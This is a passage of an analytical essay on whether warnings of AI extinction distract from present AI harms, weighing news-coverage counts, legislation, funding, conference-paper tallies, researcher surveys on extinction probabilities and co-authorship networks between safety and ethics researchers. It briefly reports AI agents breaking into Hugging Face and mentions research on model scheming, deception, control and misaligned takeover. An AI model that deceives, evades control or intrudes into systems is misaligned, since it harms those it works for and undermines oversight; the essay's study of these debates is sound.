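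Ratings are also a weak test because a participant can give every risk ten out of ten, while a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of reading them for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

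As a claim about public concern, then, the distraction claim is probably false in the short run. Nobody has tested it over years.

### News coverage

Talk of extinction takes up less of the news than its critics might expect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported a negative effect of AI, published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and threats to rights, including discrimination and invasions of privacy, and only 7.2 per cent covered existential risks. The categories overlap because one article can report several harms.

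These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It often chose a different category from the human coders, though usually a plausible one. The societal category also includes speculation, such as the worry that AI might one day run financial markets nobody understands, so it doesn't measure only present harms.

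Existential risk's small share of coverage could still matter to a narrow subject such as discrimination, which appeared in 13 per cent of the articles. That figure could have reached 20 per cent if editors had replaced every article about existential risk with one about discrimination, though there is no reason to think they would have. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes 2018 research which found that nearly 60 per cent of British articles on AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The research predates ChatGPT, but it suggests that coverage of present harms competes for space with product launches at least as much as with articles about existential risk.

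Counting articles also doesn't measure how prominent they are. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers, which found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that one researcher's resignation this year drew more coverage than the summer's break-ins.

Talk of extinction had clearly not driven present harms out of the news by October 2024. We don't know whether it slowed the growth in coverage of those harms, because an average over nearly three years can't show one subject falling as another rises. We also can't learn anything from that average about the alarm of 2026.

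### Laws and company rules

Swoboda and colleagues found few signs in recent decisions that lawmakers in the United States had turned away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in 2023 when warnings of extinction were at their height, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The British government did emphasise existential risk at its AI Safety Summit in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting. Climate summits similarly spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution.

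Those who doubt that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms rely partly on evidence that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023 on laws, online searches and grants. He found that policy still addressed present harms, that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations were still receiving money.

Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety community than to its critics. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They had some stake in the answer, though the laws they cite are easy to check. A more serious weakness is that they have no comparison case. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, but nobody knows whether he would have signed stronger ones if he had never heard warnings of extinction. To find out, researchers could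 compare similar states or countries where the warnings arrived at different times.

The examples are also getting old. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that AI safety has since moved political attention away from harms to the public, and cites 2025 announcements from the governors of California and New York. But new rules on catastrophic risk would support the distraction claim only if they had replaced something else.

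Silva's evidence is stronger on the rules that companies write for themselves. Developers of frontier models publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Most have triggers for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but none for a model that treats racial groups differently in decisions about jobs or housing. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. If legislators copy the usual frameworks into law, the law will have the same gap. But the gap isn't evidence of displacement, because these companies might otherwise have published no framework.

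The claim that lawmakers stopped dealing with present harms is false, at least for the years that Swoboda and colleagues cover. Lawmakers may still have done less than they would have without the talk of extinction, but the evidence can't show whether they did.

### Money and researchers

Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction claim as partly about talent and funding. The claim is most plausible there, because money and working time spent on one problem are not available for another.

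Silva and a co-author used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Growth was especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after the public warnings. By 2025 safety had overtaken ethics, which stood at 6 per cent. The gap was wider at the general conferences on machine learning and language, leaving out the three that specialise in ethics, with 6.4 per cent for safety and 4.2 per cent for ethics.

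The numbers of papers do not suggest that safety crowded out ethics. Ethics papers rose nearly fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences as a whole grew to a little under three times their former size, so ethics' share of all papers rose, though far less than safety's. The proportion of ethics papers that appeared at ethics conferences fell from 40 per cent in 2020–22 to 32 per cent in 2023–25, so ethics research did not become more confined to them.

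Silva's more troubling finding is that only 11 per cent of the new safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions normally assign social bias in language models to ethics. But the pattern also appears in the words researchers use, which Silva recorded separately. Several studies found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Although the filters are a safety measure, researchers described and published the harm as an ethics problem.

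The count doesn't show where the new safety researchers came from. If a hundred people start working on safety, research on present harms loses them only if they would otherwise have worked on a problem such as bias, rather than on making image generators faster. Safety and ethics together made up only about 12 per cent of the papers in 2025, so there were far more people to recruit from outside the two fields than from within them. Tracking individual researchers' publications over time could show which fields they left.

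The evidence on funding is patchier. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a million dollars over three years in 2021, and 1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the warnings had begun. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the second grant is weak evidence of how the warnings affected funding. Later sources show that funding continued. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 60 organisations that the fund and 17 partners supported that year, with much of the support going to work on present harms. In May 2026, Partnership on AI received 500,000 dollars from Humanity AI, a new pool of philanthropic money for AI that serves the public (Partnership on AI, 2026). *AI Ethics Grants*, a vendor's blog post (Almeida, 2026), puts the total from ten foundations at half a billion dollars, but does not separate money promised from money spent.

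Some funders do favour alignment. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute as examples. It also suggests cost as one reason. A computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a careful study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder that wants many papers will therefore prefer technical work, whatever it believes about extinction.

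Present harms were also neglected before the warnings of extinction began. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, in which fewer than a third of the calls for AI projects mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Even foundations that care about present harms seldom pay for independent checks on the systems people already use, and prefer to fund advocacy, journalism and policy research. More money for work on present harms therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to more audits like *Gender Shades*.

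AI safety research has grown much faster than AI ethics research, and some funders have chosen it over work focused on people. Nobody has shown that ethics research lost money or researchers as a result. That claim is still the version of the distraction argument most worth investigating, because resources are the hardest thing to share.

### The reverse charge

Some people in the safety community could make the opposite complaint, that present harms take attention from extreme risks. They could cite Silva's count, in which just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or "control", which means limiting what a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. These are the subjects people usually have in mind when they warn of catastrophe.

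But ethics researchers didn't take those places. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Such work may also help prevent a catastrophe, so 28 is too low a figure for everything relevant to extreme risks. That figure also leaves out preprints.

Newsom's veto is a better example for the reverse charge, because he complained that the bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. But he also said that it might burden California's companies and hold back innovation, which is an objection based on commercial competition. News coverage doesn't settle the matter either. Existential risk receives much less space than jobs or privacy, but this could reflect how many people have lost a job or had their data misused.

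Hoes and Gilardi's design could directly test the reverse charge, that talk of present harms draws attention from extinction, because one of their groups read only about immediate dangers. But their regressions measure only the effect of reading about extinction. For now, there is even less evidence for the reverse charge than for the original.

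## What AI researchers say worries them

Surveys of AI researchers seem to support both sides of the dispute. Only 3 per cent of the researchers surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) named existential risk as their greatest worry. But half of a similar group, surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent or more.

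O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) wanted to know what was on researchers' minds, while the surveys Grace leads for AI Impacts, an organisation in Berkeley, ask researchers for forecasts. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports the main figures.

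Others have surveyed people who specialise in AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks. In February 2026, people about to attend a summit on existential security answered a poll, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews.

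| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors from five AI conferences and a journal | October 2023 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers to this version) |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | Malicious use 10.6%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
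| The same 4,260 | June–July 2024 | Balance of risks and benefits | 87% say benefits outweigh or balance risks |
| 1,580 authors from the same conferences and journal | December 2024 | Probability of extinction or similar, as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 272 experts on AI risk | September–November 2025 | Severity of 24 risks over five years | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information rated worst |
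| 59 leaders and thinkers in the safety community | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |

### How one person can give both answers

A researcher who works on image recognition might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and be almost certain that fabricated videos, one of which has already fooled her father, will mislead voters at the next election. She could say that misinformation worries her most without contradicting her estimate of extinction risk, because 5 per cent spread evenly over the rest of the century is about 0.07 per cent a year, or one chance in 1,400.

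A researcher's greatest worry isn't always the problem she thinks most deserves extra effort. She might worry most about another problem and still want more people to work on preventing extinction, just as someone who worries about money every day and hardly ever thinks about fire may still insure the house.

Many researchers do seem to combine these views. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 per cent said that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent said so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent were as concerned about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian governments controlling their people, and about growing inequality. Only 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, even though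 AI Impacts ran the survey. Yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment in the same survey was 10 per cent.

A researcher can also take the risks seriously and be optimistic overall. The 87 per cent in the UCL survey includes people who think the benefits balance the risks, and those risks may be large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite Luye Bao and others' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 per cent of whom saw both high risks and high benefits.

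### What the 3 per cent leaves out

The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. Of the 4,260 who sent usable replies, 3,718 answered the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted these answers into 51 categories, placing some in two or three.

With so many categories, even the most common answer, malicious use, reached only 10.6 per cent. Existential risk, at 3.4 per cent, was not far behind privacy (4.0) and bias (4.5), which are central concerns of the ethics community. Few researchers in the survey put either extinction or bias first. Present harms lead clearly only when several are combined. Misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality together account for up to 28 per cent of the answers.

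Adding related categories together also raises the figure for extreme risks. Besides "existential risk", the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is coming and we aren't ready for it. Together, these five categories would cover 12 per cent of the answers if none overlapped, and 4 per cent if they overlapped as much as possible. The true share is between the two, but could be higher if some people who wrote about malicious use were thinking of engineered pandemics. Going by the team's own categories, though, nearly nine in ten researchers were most worried about something else.

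The figures also depend on who replied. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8 per cent compared with 4 per cent), and 81 per cent of respondents were men. About half the sample thought AGI was inevitable, and these researchers were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent).

### What the 5 and 10 per cent leave out

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version covered any future advance in AI, the second covered only the next hundred years, and the third covered extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues reported median probabilities of 5 per cent for the first two versions and 10 per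 cent for the third.

These answers are inconsistent, because AI can't be more likely to destroy humanity by escaping control than to destroy it in any way at all. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual made this mistake, but mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of progress. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

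The rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent between the two surveys also overstates the change in opinion. People like round numbers, and if many of them choose either 5 or 10, a few changes of mind can double the median. The mean, which very high answers pull up, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the answers from December 2024 varied widely. A quarter of researchers gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of their views on the size of the risk, but about three quarters put it at 1 per cent or higher, so most agree that it isn't negligible. A researcher can't tell from this alone whether her own work would reduce the risk.

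People who report surveys can change the meaning of an answer too. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about a panel of AI experts, originally presented one result as the probability of a "rapid" scenario. The organisers had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. An expert could give that answer and still be quite sure that a different scenario would be the closest match. The organisers corrected the wording after a critic complained.

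Researchers' views on what should be done are more useful for setting priorities than these probabilities. In December 2024, 72 per cent favoured more or much more safety research. That majority must include many people who worry more about misinformation than about extinction. But they didn't have to say what should get less money or time in return. Researchers also disagreed about speed. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

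### The argument over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey undermines the findings. In their view, asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much their concerns vary. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the related objection that asking about extinction in this way puts the idea into people's heads.

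A questionnaire that accepts only numbers can hide doubt, because it leaves out researchers who think nobody knows enough to give one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to make an estimate.

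Katja Grace defends her survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts, but thinks they matter for two reasons. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. These are good reasons to run the survey, but they don't justify treating the median answer as a measurement of the risk.

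An open question also shapes the answers, because it brings out whatever comes to mind first, which may be whatever has been in the news. Asking for "one thing" also excludes everything in second place. O'Donovan and colleagues somewhat overstate their finding when they say that only 3 per cent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, because they asked what worried researchers, not where effort should go. They also conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. That may be good advice, but someone who names misinformation as her greatest worry hasn't said that others should stop studying extinction.

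Critics also suspect that people who fear extinction were more willing to take part in AI Impacts' surveys. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid people to respond, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. She can also point out that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines more intelligent than people.

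This makes it unlikely that a few committed worriers produced the result. But it also makes the result less informative, because these people said they had hardly thought about the subject. Their answer of 5 per cent may mean little more than that they thought the outcome unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey, which she says had a response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for hers in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6 per cent. The difference comes from what they count:

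- 7,595 people started the survey, which is 7.6 per cent of those invited.
- 5,318 finished it, or 5.3 per cent.
- 4,260 gave answers the team could use, or 4.3 per cent. The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent form.

AI Impacts' response rate had fallen by December 2024, when 2,052 of the 19,874 people it invited replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 were left, or 8 per cent of the invitations. That is still nearly twice the UCL figure, and Grace did more to check whether the people who replied resembled those who didn't. But in both surveys, more than nine in ten of the people invited are missing from the results. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs were probably more likely to answer.

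The questions must be the main reason the two headline figures disagree, because the December 2024 survey contains the same apparent contradiction within a single sample. Better response rates therefore wouldn't make the figures agree.

### Asking people who study the risks

Most people who write AI papers don't work on risk, so Saeri and colleagues surveyed people who do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to a famous colleague. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

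Each expert rated only the risks that he or she claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts on average gave these probabilities of a catastrophic result for the five risks they rated most severe:

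- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm by misuse or by accident: 21.5 per cent.
- People using AI to carry out cyberattacks or to make and use weapons: 21 per cent.
- AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands: 18 per cent.
- Competition that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems: 16.6 per cent.
- False or misleading information: 12.8 per cent.

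"Catastrophic" meant something far smaller than extinction here, so these figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' medians, which look much less alarming. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars, or damage of similar severity to something like democracy. In Grey and Segerie's scheme, a catastrophe has to affect about a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from 10 billion dollars because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who gave false information a 13 per cent chance of being catastrophic may have been thinking of losses to investors.

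The study is especially useful because the experts judged both communities' risks on the same scale, and the two sets of risks ended up mixed together in the ranking. Even if governments and companies took sensible and affordable precautions, the experts still put the probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Misalignment, which most people would call the safety community's central subject, fell to 9 per cent. The differences are small, and the scale has to equate deaths with damage to elections, so the ranking is only approximate.

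Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and again their concerns didn't match the severity ratings. People relying too heavily on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked eighth among their concerns but only twentieth by severity. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because only experts who knew about a risk rated its severity. But the difference suggests that even specialists answer differently when asked what worries them than when asked how much damage a risk would do.

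Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so a researcher can't use their ranking alone to choose a project.

### Who turns up

Experts could nominate themselves for the Delphi study, and Saeri and colleagues warn that those who did may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

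This problem is more serious in the summit poll. Its median of 25 per cent comes from people who lead or shape the safety community, and few people would join that community if they thought the danger was imaginary. They have also thought about the subject far more than most people who write AI papers, so their opinion deserves attention. But the poll can't show how much of their concern comes from what they know and how much from the beliefs that brought them into the field. It also includes only those who agreed to publish their answers.

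In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a talk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median listener put existential risk from AI between 40 and 60 per cent before the talk and between 60 and 80 per cent afterwards. The earlier figure is roughly ten times the median among researchers in 2023, though the Harvard question also told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. The 89 people in the comparison had chosen to attend an event about the book, so their answers are very weak evidence of what the public thinks.

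Selection can also lower an estimate. Kestin and Soares note that someone who expected AI to end in disaster might not choose a career in building it. If so, surveys of AI researchers would miss some of the most worried people.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Only the Cybernews poll came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier, before either event. The older surveys can't show how many researchers have changed their minds since, or whether those who did would now change what they work on.

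*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

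The interviewees come from a group that the large surveys tend to under-represent, the people who know the most advanced AI systems best. Companies that build frontier AI now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, and 77 per cent of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations. But the interviews reached mainly those who wanted to speak.

In the Cybernews poll, nearly two thirds of respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. But most thought the greatest dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society, and almost half expected its long-term effect to be good. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) apparently describes the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving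 systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

Comparing this with the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 does not show that the break-in changed researchers' minds, because Cybernews asked different people a different question. With only 103 respondents, a result near 40 per cent could also be wrong by almost 10 points either way, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Finding out whether opinion has changed would require asking the same researchers the 2024 questions again.

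## How separate the two communities are, and whether they should join forces

The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed took both communities' risks seriously, but the published record shows that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together or read each other's papers. They are still less separate than they appear from the headline figures. Whether bringing them together would help is a different question.

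### Who writes papers with whom

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose there are four safety researchers and four ethics researchers, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Five lines join safety researchers to each other, three join ethics researchers to each other, and two cross between the groups. Eight of the ten lines stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. If the researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, one would expect about 43 per cent, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are within a group.

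Roytburg and Miller drew such a network for the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers among their 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one community, compared with the roughly half expected by chance for two groups of similar size. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. Both can be lower than the overall figure because a co-authorship between the communities counts against each of them, but only once in the total. In the imaginary network, the figures for the two communities would be 71 and 60 per cent.

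The overall figure seems to show that researchers who lean towards safety mostly write with others who do, and likewise for ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe it differently, as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one field. But a researcher with only safety papers and one with only ethics papers can't have written anything together, because a joint paper would be on both records. About half the authors had work that touched both fields, and the three percentages fit together exactly if each of these people is counted on the side they lean towards.

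Co-authors also get similar labels partly because each author's label comes from his or her papers, so a joint paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) pushes everyone who wrote it towards safety. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and found the real network significantly more divided than the shuffled versions. But shuffling also removes the similarity that joint papers create, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1 per cent that similarity explains.

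The labels depend on two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the lists caught 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, remove the irrelevant papers, which cut the collection from 11,831 to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and each agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

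That second step fixed much of the problem, but the model only decided whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the keywords still determined which side it was on. For example, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining a refused loan to the applicant would count as safety if no other word matched.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at how easily one could get from one community to the other. In the imaginary network, suppose that both crossing lines belong to the same safety researcher. Every route between the groups then runs through her, and if she left the field the groups would have no connection at all. In the real network, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. (The paper's summary attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about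 authors.)

This apparent fragility is weak evidence about how divided the fields are. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the routes. In most networks of this kind, a few people have very many co-authors, so most routes between any two groups will pass through them.

Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6 per cent are within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each community and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from the safety community. They may be more like several small groups than a single rival camp, which would make it difficult for anyone to negotiate on their behalf.

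### Who answers whose arguments

Co-authorship misses some of the contact between the fields, since researchers can also learn from papers they didn't help write. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked instead at what researchers in each field write about the other. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between ethics and safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they built the safety half by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection. Kasirzadeh, who also developed the idea of accumulative risk, works partly at Google DeepMind.

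They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One measures engagement, or how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other measures integration, or how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Counting a score of 3 or 4 as high gives four modes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
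| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

A paper that measures bias in a hiring tool and never discusses loss of control is disengaged. It would be confronting the safety community if it argued that talk of loss of control was an excuse for ignoring such tools. A bridging paper might use a safety method, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, to study whose values the model ends up with. Coexistence is supposed to mean that researchers share a platform but talk past each other. The scoring doesn't quite capture this, because a paper in that group must explicitly connect the two fields' concerns to get a high integration score, so some of the 72 papers may be more constructive than the name implies.

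Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers they could score as disengaged, but this doesn't mean that those papers never mention the other field. A quarter of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers refer to it, mostly in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper's silence doesn't show that anyone refused. An engineer who makes a robot's vision more reliable in fog has little reason to discuss racial justice or superintelligence. A useful comparison would be how often papers in one branch of safety discuss the positions of another branch.

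A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because by then they had seen the model's reasons.

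The check included only 100 papers that the model classified as disengaged. If 2 per cent of all the papers with that label belonged in another group, the sample would contain about two of them and the full collection 67. That would be a large addition to the 163 papers in the rare modes, so the exact sizes of those groups are uncertain. The main finding would hold, because disengagement would still exceed 90 per cent.

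Ethics accounts for 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety for 38 of the 59 that build bridges. This may reflect the safety community's growing money and influence rather than greater friendliness, since a group in that position has less reason to attack. The true amount of hostility is probably greater on both sides, because the collection does not include social media quarrels or books such as Bender and Hanna's.

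Researchers who engage with the other community mostly discuss values and governance, and hardly ever how to build AI. About 30 per cent of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

### How people enter the safety field

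Counting papers can't explain why the communities grew apart. In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began studying how the safety field recruits people and spreads its ideas. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes the field as having an "epistemic culture", the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the habits by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on.

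Most people who advocated AI safety came from communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism or existential risk. A growing number of newcomers had no connection with these ideas, but they still had to go through institutions that the older members had shaped. The work of shaping these institutions, known in the field as "field-building", includes funding, research, social events and career advice. A student who only wants to make language models more reliable may therefore get her first grant and her first professional advice from people who think extinction is the main problem. This can influence what she works on even if nobody persuades her of that view.

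Ahmed suspects that the result is a monoculture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts in the field, provides some evidence against this. Many of them believed that the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Both accounts could be true, since people can enter a field by the same route and later disagree. Ahmed also describes the safety community as worried about a time hundreds of years away, but many of its members expect a crisis within a decade or two.

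Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that comparable research on the ethics community is largely lacking. That community presumably has its own customs about whom to cite and which employers are respectable, and these may do as much to keep safety researchers out.

### Regrouping around society

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) thought that the two factions were arguing with the wrong people. He proposed dividing AI researchers instead into "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it because it is interesting. Researchers who worry about discrimination and those who worry about superintelligence would then be on the same side, opposite colleagues who think others should deal with the consequences of their work.

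Baum traced the two groups' concerns to a shared principle, that all lives count equally. Someone who believes this will object when a court's software treats Black defendants more harshly. She may also conclude that future lives count as much as present ones, and that there could be so many of them that the court's software matters little by comparison. Baum suggested that both groups could promote a professional norm of caring about consequences, do technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and support policies that apply to all AI. He also advised them to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, because that is what politicians and most researchers care about.

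Baum's proposal is out of date in one respect. In 2018 a researcher who ignored consequences could be a professor who loved puzzles, but today such a researcher is more likely to work for a company that wants to sell a product. Companies also claim to be improving society. Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed, would count as a societalist, although both communities oppose him. A group that includes everyone who wants AI to do good is too broad to agree on much. Baum's norm is still useful within a university department, where a student may never have heard anyone ask what her work is for.

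### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

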